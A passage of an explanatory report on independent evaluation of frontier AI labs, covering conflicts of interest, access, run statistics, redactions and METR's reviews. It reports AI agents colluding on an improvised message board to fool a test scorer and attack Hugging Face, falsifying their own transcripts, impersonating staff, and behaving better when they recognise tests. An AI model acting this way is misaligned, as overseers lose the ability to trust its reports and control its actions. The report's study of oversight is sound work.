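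It is too early to say whether the conflict will affect Faculty's findings. Accenture could reduce the conflict by separating the evaluators from the staff who sell Claude and ensuring that nobody's pay or promotion in Faculty depends on those sales. Anthropic has also been discussing a pilot in which METR would pay for some embedded evaluation itself. If Faculty and METR examined the same questions, readers could compare what a paid and an unpaid evaluator found at the same company.

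### The case for paid evaluators

Few people can evaluate frontier models well. A rule that excluded everyone with past or present ties to a developer would exclude many of the people who understand how companies train these models. Replacing them with people who have no conflicts but lack expertise would make evaluations worse.

Unpaid work is also hard to expand. METR's $71 million is a lot for a nonprofit, but less well-known evaluators cannot count on such donors, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion. An evaluator that works below cost may have to skip part of the work, as auditors in Gujarat apparently did. Apollo's request for market pay therefore seems reasonable. Better pay was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat, which also stopped the plants from choosing and paying their own auditors.

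Reputation may keep paid evaluators honest. Forum AI, a company that has experts evaluate AI, argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that people with well-known names have too much to lose from a quiet compromise. The company has an interest in saying so, and the argument holds only if an evaluator's customers want accuracy. In Gujarat the customers wanted a pass, so a reputation for leniency was good for business. AI evaluators have a wider readership, including rival researchers and governments, so reputation probably does more to keep them honest. But when only one evaluator has seen an unreleased model, readers will often have no way to find the evaluator's errors and so cannot punish them.

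A better argument is that developers sometimes want to know the truth. The plants in Gujarat bought audits because a court had ordered them to. Anthropic or OpenAI can commission a test to find a dangerous fault before its customers do, and a flattering report would not help with that. This seems right for confidential tests during development, but less so for a report the company will show to customers or the government. If contracts and laws increasingly demand a clean report, AI developers will have more reason to want one even if it is inaccurate, as the plants did.

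### Remedies

Developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and let someone else spend it. No single developer could then cut off funding to an evaluator that had criticised it. But if the developers jointly controlled the fund, they could still withhold money from an evaluator they all disliked. The plants in Gujarat had no such control, because the researchers raised the money.

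Even with a common fund, each developer could pick a lenient evaluator unless a third party, such as a regulator or an association with no developers on its board, made the appointments. Because so few evaluators are available, the third party would have to choose them by speciality and rotate them where it could, instead of drawing lots. The developer might be allowed to object on specific grounds, such as poor security, but not to name a replacement.

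Until such a body exists, developers could at least pay evaluators before anyone knows the result. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit-rating agencies required upfront payment. A contract for several years would go further, because the developer could not respond to a harsh report in the first year by refusing to renew for the second.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for evaluations and includes a list of questions about conflicts of interest. METR contributed to it, according to METR's *Careers* page, and several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. In a disclosure under the standard, SecureBio reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test Astra before release, and that it got four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The disclosure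 allowed readers to discount the result, but SecureBio still had to narrow its assessment.

Disclosure also has to come in time. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, became public only after the benchmark's release, which was too late. If METR cannot remove a conflict, it promises to disclose it in the assessment itself, where readers are most likely to see it.

A cooling-off period would stop evaluators' staff from joining a developer for, say, a year after testing its models. Staff would then have less reason to use an evaluation to impress a possible employer. But fewer specialists might become evaluators, since developers are the main employers of people with their skills. When someone moves from a developer to an evaluator, a rule like Apollo's can bar her from evaluating her former employer while she still owns its shares.

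Researchers who test a model without an invitation avoid most of these conflicts, because the developer neither chose nor paid them. They could do for AI some of what the backcheckers did in Gujarat, where the checks were unannounced and the colleges that made them never audited those plants for a fee. But these researchers need protection from the developer, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's open letter asks companies to promise. To be useful, the promise would have to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because a researcher who loses her account cannot finish the test.

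Someone other than the developer would also have to decide which researchers had acted in good faith. Otherwise the company could threaten its critics while protecting researchers who praised it, and so would again be choosing its own evaluators. Even with full protection, uninvited researchers could show that an evaluator's report on the public product was too generous, but they could not check the evaluator's claims about an unreleased model or the company's internal records.

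## Access: what an evaluator must see to support a conclusion

An evaluator can support conclusions only about what it can examine. A researcher with an ordinary subscription can show that a public model gives out dangerous instructions, because a single transcript proves it. To show that the model could never do so, or that its developer would notice if it did, she needs to see much more, most of it on the developer's computers.

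*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what an evaluator can do with a model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has. An evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another. For example, an evaluator who spends three months with a public chatbot will learn almost nothing about how the developer trained it.

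### What each kind of access can support

An evaluator who uses the public product can find faults that customers might also run into. But the product's safeguards may hide some of the model's abilities, which still matter because someone may find a way around the safeguards. Limits on the number of requests may also leave the evaluator with too few results for reliable statistics.

For this reason, some developers give evaluators a version without safeguards. If skilled testers cannot get useful help with a weapon from that version, the public product is unlikely to provide it either. But testing this version does not measure how well the safeguards work, so an evaluator who wants to judge both the model's capabilities and its safeguards needs both versions. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a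 guide to setting the model up as a coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. The answers were useful background, but they were OpenAI's own claims.

The chain of thought helps an evaluator tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, refused, or did badly on purpose. A written plan to deceive is strong evidence of deception, but its absence is much weaker evidence of honesty.

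With deeper access, evaluators can study the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while working on an answer). They can also retrain it. If a short round of retraining makes a model good at a task it had failed, the earlier failure was poor evidence that it lacked the ability. Copies of the model saved earlier in training can show when a behaviour appeared. Researchers still cannot determine a model's aims directly from this information, but Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that attacks using a model's internals test it more thoroughly than questions alone.

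An evaluator needs training data and records to support claims about why a model behaves as it does. The evaluator can use them to check whether the developer trained the model on the evaluator's test questions or rewarded it for runs in which it deceived someone, but they don't show what the model does once staff start using it.

To conclude that a company would catch a misbehaving agent, an evaluator has to examine the company as well as the model. This includes reviewing the company's monitoring systems, incident reports and records of internal use, and talking to staff. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. A document that predates the review is usually better evidence than an answer written for it, because the document's author was not trying to satisfy the evaluator.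 But if the company selects the documents, the evaluator cannot rule out that others contradict them.

Not every test needs all this. Charnock and colleagues suggest that querying a model, with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. For a model with a sudden large gain in capabilities, they recommend full access to its internals and comprehensive information. They also note that more access can correct false alarms, because evaluators have the context to recognise a faulty test and the time to run it again.

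### How many test runs are enough?

Suppose an agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting records it should keep each time it runs. The chance that an evaluator sees no deletion in *n* runs is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 74% for 300 runs and about 5% for 3,000.

An evaluator has usually seen no instance of a behaviour and wants to know how common it could still be. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, the upper limit at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the behaviour could still occur in up to 1 run in 100, and after 3,000, in up to 1 in 1,000.

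Whether that is reassuring depends on how much people use the model. If a company runs its agents a million times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 incidents daily. To bring the upper limit down to one incident a day, the evaluator would need about 3 million clean runs.

Time can be as limiting as cost. If each run takes two hours and the evaluator can do 50 at once, 3,000 runs take five days of continuous testing. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. On that schedule, an evaluator who discovered on the fourth day that her test was faulty would not have time to repeat it.

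Deeper access that shows the probability a model assigns to each possible next word may let an evaluator spot a rare answer without generating thousands of samples. This works well when the dangerous choice depends on a word or two, but it helps much less with an agent that takes hundreds of steps and could cause the same harm in many different ways.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario often aren't. If a model always misbehaves in 1% of situations and never in the rest, an evaluator with 10 scenarios has about a 90% chance of missing the fault, even if she runs each scenario 300 times. With 300 different scenarios run once each, the chance is about 5%. Variety becomes harder to achieve as the thing being tested grows. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds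 many more sources of variation.

Evaluation awareness is a more serious problem. If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, only 300 of 3,000 runs can reveal a fault, and the chance of missing the one-in-1,000 behaviour returns to 74%. If it recognises every test, more runs do not help. The 3/*n* limit would still be correct for the model's behaviour in tests, but would not apply to its behaviour elsewhere. Evaluators cannot simply correct for this, because the model's output may not show which tests it recognised.

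Records of a model's ordinary work inside the company are therefore especially valuable. There are far more of them than any evaluator could generate, and most come from real tasks. But a person or a monitor has to notice the bad behaviour in them. If the monitor catches only half the cases, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*. The records also have to be complete. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as critical security infrastructure.

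### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what an evaluator can conclude with some of this internal access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly progress was accelerating or slowing. METR assessed the companies' internal use of AI from 16 February to 16 March instead of waiting for a model release.

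METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

METR asked whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Capability tests mainly provide evidence about means. How models behave and what they write while working can show signs of a motive. To judge opportunity, METR needed to know how well the companies' security and monitoring would work against such an attempt.

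It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. The conclusion is about what could have happened, not how likely it was.

The evidence on opportunity was uneven across the four companies. At Anthropic, METR could draw on an exercise in which one of its own staff attacked the company's monitoring from inside. The report's summary mentions no such exercise at the other three companies, so METR presumably relied more on what they told it about their safeguards.

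None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes for accuracy or to add information. This gave METR considerable editorial independence, but each company could redact its own non-public information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the conclusions. A company could also leave without public notice before approving any disclosure, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth developer took part and then withdrew.

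METR said it offered the silent exit partly to maintain good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing these compromises, but they show that an evaluator may have to make concessions to get access. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

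### Employee-level access at Anthropic

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and that Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Neither pledge settled what access evaluators would have in practice. Employees' access varies by role, and a new recruit in the sales department, for example, probably cannot open the records of a training run.

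The evaluators' open letter of 18 September was more precise, since it specified the same access that a company's highly privileged employees have. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose redactions and any limits on access.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work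 on alignment risks.

This comes close to what the letter asked for, but excluding architecture could make it harder to judge how much a model can reason without writing anything readable. METR might still be able to reach a conclusion on that point if Anthropic allows the kind of interviews Redwood Research has proposed.

METR's access is also exceptional within Anthropic's programme, where it is in the highest of three tiers. Reuters reports that SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators conduct narrow investigations, and that it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest, but not employee-like access.

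Six people can read only a fraction of the material such access covers. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades, in comments published by Global Security Mag. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He has a point, and METR could reasonably concentrate on a few questions and say which ones it left out. But METR would still need broad access to decide for itself which questions were most important.

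### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI described its agreements of 16 November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as a first phase. The agreements differ considerably from one another and from METR's arrangement with Anthropic. The table draws on Reuters, UA.News, thezvi and Mother Jones. A dash means that none of these sources reports the term.

| Evaluator and developer | Team | Duration | Scope | Who chooses the interviewees | What the developer may withhold |
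|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people | – | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Customer data, legally privileged information, architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people | 4 months | Four claims about whether models subvert oversight | OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest people | Information that is infeasible to provide, a security risk or valuable intellectual property |
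| METR at OpenAI | – | – | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | – | 6 weeks | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI | Models and documents it has not approved in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | Analysis of models' internals during training | – | – |

Apollo's four claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that demanding tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide code, data, training results and intermediate checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is valuable but hard to check, because an unfavourable document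 may also contain intellectual property.

Critics said the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. When approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, called the original pledge an "awkward overpromise".

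The rule about employees may matter more than the choice of interviewees. If 5 people in a division of 200 knew about a serious problem, even an evaluator who picked 10 interviewees at random would have only about a 23% chance of including at least one of them. Letting the five come forward would be far more effective, but they are less likely to do so if the company will hear about it first. Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, wrote that former colleagues were already afraid to speak.

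OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. According to WXPR, OpenAI also said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. The company says it bases access on what each evaluation needs, and ITPro quotes it as saying that the access lets evaluators look for "failures we may not have anticipated". METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has selected. Apollo, which has an interest in the arrangement, called its pilot an ambitious first step.

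There is a reasonable case for starting small. Transluce can judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests have gaps without reading anyone's messages, and METR may well find something important in a single training run. An agreed scope also keeps the work manageable for the developer's staff, who, as Charnock and colleagues point out, have to spend time setting up safeguards and supervising outside access.

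But the case does not address the charge that OpenAI promised something else. Employees do not normally need approval for each colleague they talk to. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse, because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier without them. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo will cover part of that question by examining whether safeguards would detect subversion, but an evaluator would need broader records to answer the rest.

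The assessment's scope was narrow, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader one. According to Mother Jones, METR had written in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results affect release decisions. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed to a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope. If OpenAI widens access in both, its description of the programme as a first phase will look much more credible.

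### The security cost of access

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. An evaluator given a version of a model that never refuses requests could misuse it, or someone could steal the evaluator's access credentials. Charnock and colleagues warn that even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help a competitor work out the model's size and design. An evaluator who works with several companies may also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

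METR had two security incidents of its own in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to a developer's public models through METR's account. A METR researcher had put the key in an app on a server that anyone could reach, and a flaw had disabled the login check. The attackers used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits that the developer had given METR for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR found the theft hard to distinguish from its own heavy use of models, and had no way to cap spending on the credits.

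In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems. METR had accidentally loaded sensitive model data into a database behind a public website, and a bug could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR took the interface offline. The attackers had probed the same place but apparently not found the bug. METR (2026) believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident, but treated both as near misses and invested more in security.

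The theft in March would have been much more dangerous if the key had opened an unreleased model without safeguards. Developers can therefore reasonably ask how an evaluator stores its keys before giving it access to such a model. The incidents are a weaker argument against embedding evaluators with the developer, because embedded evaluators can work on the developer's own machines.

In July 2026, OpenAI began a three-week pilot in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. A break-in at METR would therefore not have exposed what was on the devices. But an escort may make employees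 speak less freely, because a colleague is listening.

Such precautions do not stop evaluators from remembering what they have seen, and AI companies worry that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals. Contracts can forbid this. METR also limits which of its employees know what, and its most restrictive confidentiality level keeps information siloed within the organisation. An evaluator could go further and use separate teams for competing developers, though this would make the companies harder to compare.

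Tests can also endanger people outside both organisations. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October when agents from an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. The agents reached no private data. An evaluator that runs capable agents needs to contain them as carefully as a developer does.

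Evaluators also have secrets to protect. When they send test questions to a model on a developer's servers, the developer may be able to record them and later train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is difficult to fully trust evaluators' independence or results unless they have adequate privacy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this arrangement to matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by governments.

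The technology is improving. MINT Research reports that the secure computation for one confidential biosecurity benchmark took just over a minute, but Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large computations. The tools are also designed for testing models, so an evaluator who wants to know how a company handled an incident still has to read its records and talk to the people involved.

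## Publication: who decides what the public learns

An evaluator may reach a conclusion and still be unable to publish it, because much of her evidence belongs to the developer and she has usually agreed to keep it confidential. What the public learns depends on the terms of that agreement and on how much she chooses to publish within them.

### Forms of editorial control

Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring system misses 30 of 100 simulated attacks by AI agents. A developer with a veto can block her report. One that can only redact must let the report appear but can remove the number 30 or the description of the attacks that worked. One that can only comment on a draft might object that it has since replaced the monitor, and she decides whether to mention that. Even if the contract gives the developer none of these rights, she may write only that the monitor "has some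 weaknesses" because she hopes to test the next one.

Readers can see a redaction if the evaluator marks it. If the developer vetoes publication, readers will not know that a report exists unless the contract lets the evaluator say so. Softened wording is the hardest to detect, because the evaluator may not know why she chose the milder phrase.

Comments and redactions have legitimate uses. Comments let a developer correct factual errors in a draft, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results in 2025. Redactions can remove details that are dangerous to publish. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide written for the international network of public evaluators, advises withholding attack methods that could help criminals and test questions that might end up in a model's training data. A veto is much harder to justify, because a developer that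 can redact its secrets doesn't need to suppress the rest.

METR disclosed that previous arrangements required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval, which gave those companies a veto. Companies had no such right over its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, which METR called a meaningful improvement.

A right to redact can do nearly as much damage as a veto if the developer removes the evidence that makes a conclusion believable. In a review of one of Anthropic's reports, METR (2026) judged the redactions by their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, how they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing material mattered. Only someone who has read the full text can judge whether the missing material mattered, because other readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a supplier's name or a failed experiment.

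### What a system card leaves out

A developer writes its own system cards, so it controls how they summarise outside results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it reports outside testers' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

The Canadian guide is a useful standard for such summaries. Under it, evaluators should report the purpose and method of a test, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty of the result, and their relationship with the developer. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. A card that gave only the score would make the model's lead over its rivals look more certain than the test can show. Even a card with all these details would not show which other tests the developer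 left out, or whether the evaluator agrees with the summary, so readers also need the evaluator's own report.

In November 2026, readers could compare Anthropic's and METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.7 times. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR's 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the card's figure, so the card was not necessarily wrong. But someone who read only the card could not have known that including the company's newest models gave a higher estimate.

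METR worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October, but Anthropic then redacted from METR's report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR found no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but was not confident in that finding, and readers cannot examine the reasons for either judgement. The redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

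Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This argument has force because METR was concerned about the speed of development, which the details could increase, but it would also justify redacting almost any good evidence on the subject. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

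Anthropic let METR publish an awkward conclusion. The company's chief executive had called for slower development while METR was at work, and METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. The published result supports his claim, but not very strongly, because Anthropic was preparing to go public and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly.

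### Selective publication

A developer can also mislead readers by choosing which reports to publish, even if it edits none of them. Suppose it commissions five outside tests of a model with a serious fault, and each test independently has a 0.4 chance of detecting the fault. The chance that all five detect it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the developer has about a 99% chance of getting at least one report that misses the fault. On average, it will get three.

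Now suppose that the model is sound and that each test has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. The developer is then practically certain to get at least one clean report. Since a clean report is about equally likely either way, it tells readers almost nothing. The table shows what a reader should conclude if she initially thought the model had a 50% chance of being faulty:

| What the reader knows | Chance if the model is faulty | Chance if it is sound | Her new estimate that it is faulty |
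|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five tests was clean | 99% | 100% | 50% |
| The only test was clean | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| All five tests were clean | 8% | 59% | 12% |
| Three of five tests were clean and two flagged a fault | 35% | 7% | 83% |

The evaluators in the first row may all have been competent, honest and in full control of what they wrote. Even so, a developer with a faulty model could publish clean reports from three respected evaluators, and a reader who did not know about the two unpublished tests would be wrongly reassured.

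If evaluators registered tests in advance, readers would know how many reports to expect. Before getting access, the evaluator would file a short entry with a third party, giving the model version, the question, the result that would count as a fault, and a publication date. If two of five reports failed to appear, readers would know to ask why. Registration would also make it harder to change the pass mark after seeing the results.

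A register would work less well for exploratory tests. OpenAI describes the independent testing it arranges as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods, and these teams may not know in advance what they will do. They could still register their question and the date, and explain any later changes. A developer could also get around the register by running similar tests privately and commissioning only those it expected to pass.

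OpenAI promises to report outside findings "where possible and relevant". Without a register, readers cannot rule out that it has left out a bad result, though the promise is not evidence that it has.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In another form of publication, the developer writes the risk assessment and an outsider publishes a review of it. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Readers get the developer's full argument, except for redactions, and the objections of a reviewer who has seen more of the evidence than they have.

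The first report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low and found the redactions justified on balance. It disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR did not think this applied to simple thoughts, such as noticing that it is being tested. METR therefore thought it possible, though unlikely, that the model was doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not reveal.

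Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with METR's review and an internal team's review, but did not endorse every concern. It thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish the report and both reviews without waiting for consensus.

METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed and suspected there was more. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

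METR made its sharpest criticism in May 2026, after Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's larger objection was that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research long before automating it completely.

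METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. "METR agrees with Anthropic" would therefore be an accurate but very misleading summary. The later evidence also came too late to inform the decision to release the model, and it may not exist for a model that a company uses only internally.

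METR's objection about acceleration soon became more important. In its November investigation, METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that about 80% of the current speedup at Anthropic came from AI, even though researchers there still used models mainly as assistants. Anthropic had already raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published its review of the report's misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November.

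For the March and May reviews, METR published one document on the report as it first received it and another on a revised version, with an appendix on the differences between the two. Readers can therefore see which criticisms came before Anthropic's changes, whereas they usually see only the final text when a developer comments on an outsider's draft. The format's weakness is that Anthropic chooses which dangers to assess and how to frame the argument. A reviewer can point out a missing step, as METR did in May, but still starts from the developer's list of dangers.

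### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents were taking a hacking test in which many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 700 of them joined the attack, most apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

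OpenAI supplied one of the seven agreed questions, whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

OpenAI and the researchers originally planned a two-day visit. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then asked for more and received about 200. They got the full message board record late on the last day. In their 1 August draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions.

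OpenAI commented on the draft and invited the researchers back. Before returning, the researchers offered OpenAI a choice between collecting much more data and publishing sooner with the gaps clearly described. OpenAI chose the faster option because collecting the data would have taken substantial time. On the second visit, the researchers checked how much data they were missing. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, and succeeded for only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

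It then invited the researchers back for a third visit, which brought the total to six days instead of the planned two, and gave them about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search that they could inspect. The researchers estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

The additional data changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. They found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Wijk and colleagues deserve credit for continuing to point out the gaps, and OpenAI for eventually filling most of them when it could have accepted a weaker report.

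The researchers' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained the main model involved. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says otherwise. The researchers also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on successive drafts. These edits may all have improved the report, but readers cannot judge them without the earlier drafts.

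In a footnote, the researchers wrote that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies. They were also aware that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

Few evaluators have admitted this so plainly. METR took no fee for the investigation, so the pressure did not come from a payment. Part of the motive was to serve the public, since a report that scared off other developers could leave the public knowing less about the next incident. But even when an evaluator softens a report for a good reason, readers cannot tell by how much.

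The researchers published on 26 August, simultaneously with OpenAI's own report. They had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

### The October contract talks

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two unnamed people told Reuters that in the contract talks that followed, both companies sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, and were still doing so on 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

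To protect trade secrets, the parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that, to judge a model's risk, an outsider may need information that the company considers vital intellectual property. This overlap leads to arguments, because the same redaction can protect a secret and conceal a danger.

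Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it reserves the right to approve reports only if they are by new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve full texts, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

These replies are compatible with much of what the sources said. Anthropic described its current talks, which may have changed since 5 October, and did not deny wanting approval in some cases. OpenAI's distinction between approving a text and redacting it depends on how broadly the contract defines confidential information. Reuters saw one existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing such information without the company's consent. Such a clause works much like a veto if nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a company counts as confidential.

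### The terms Apollo accepted

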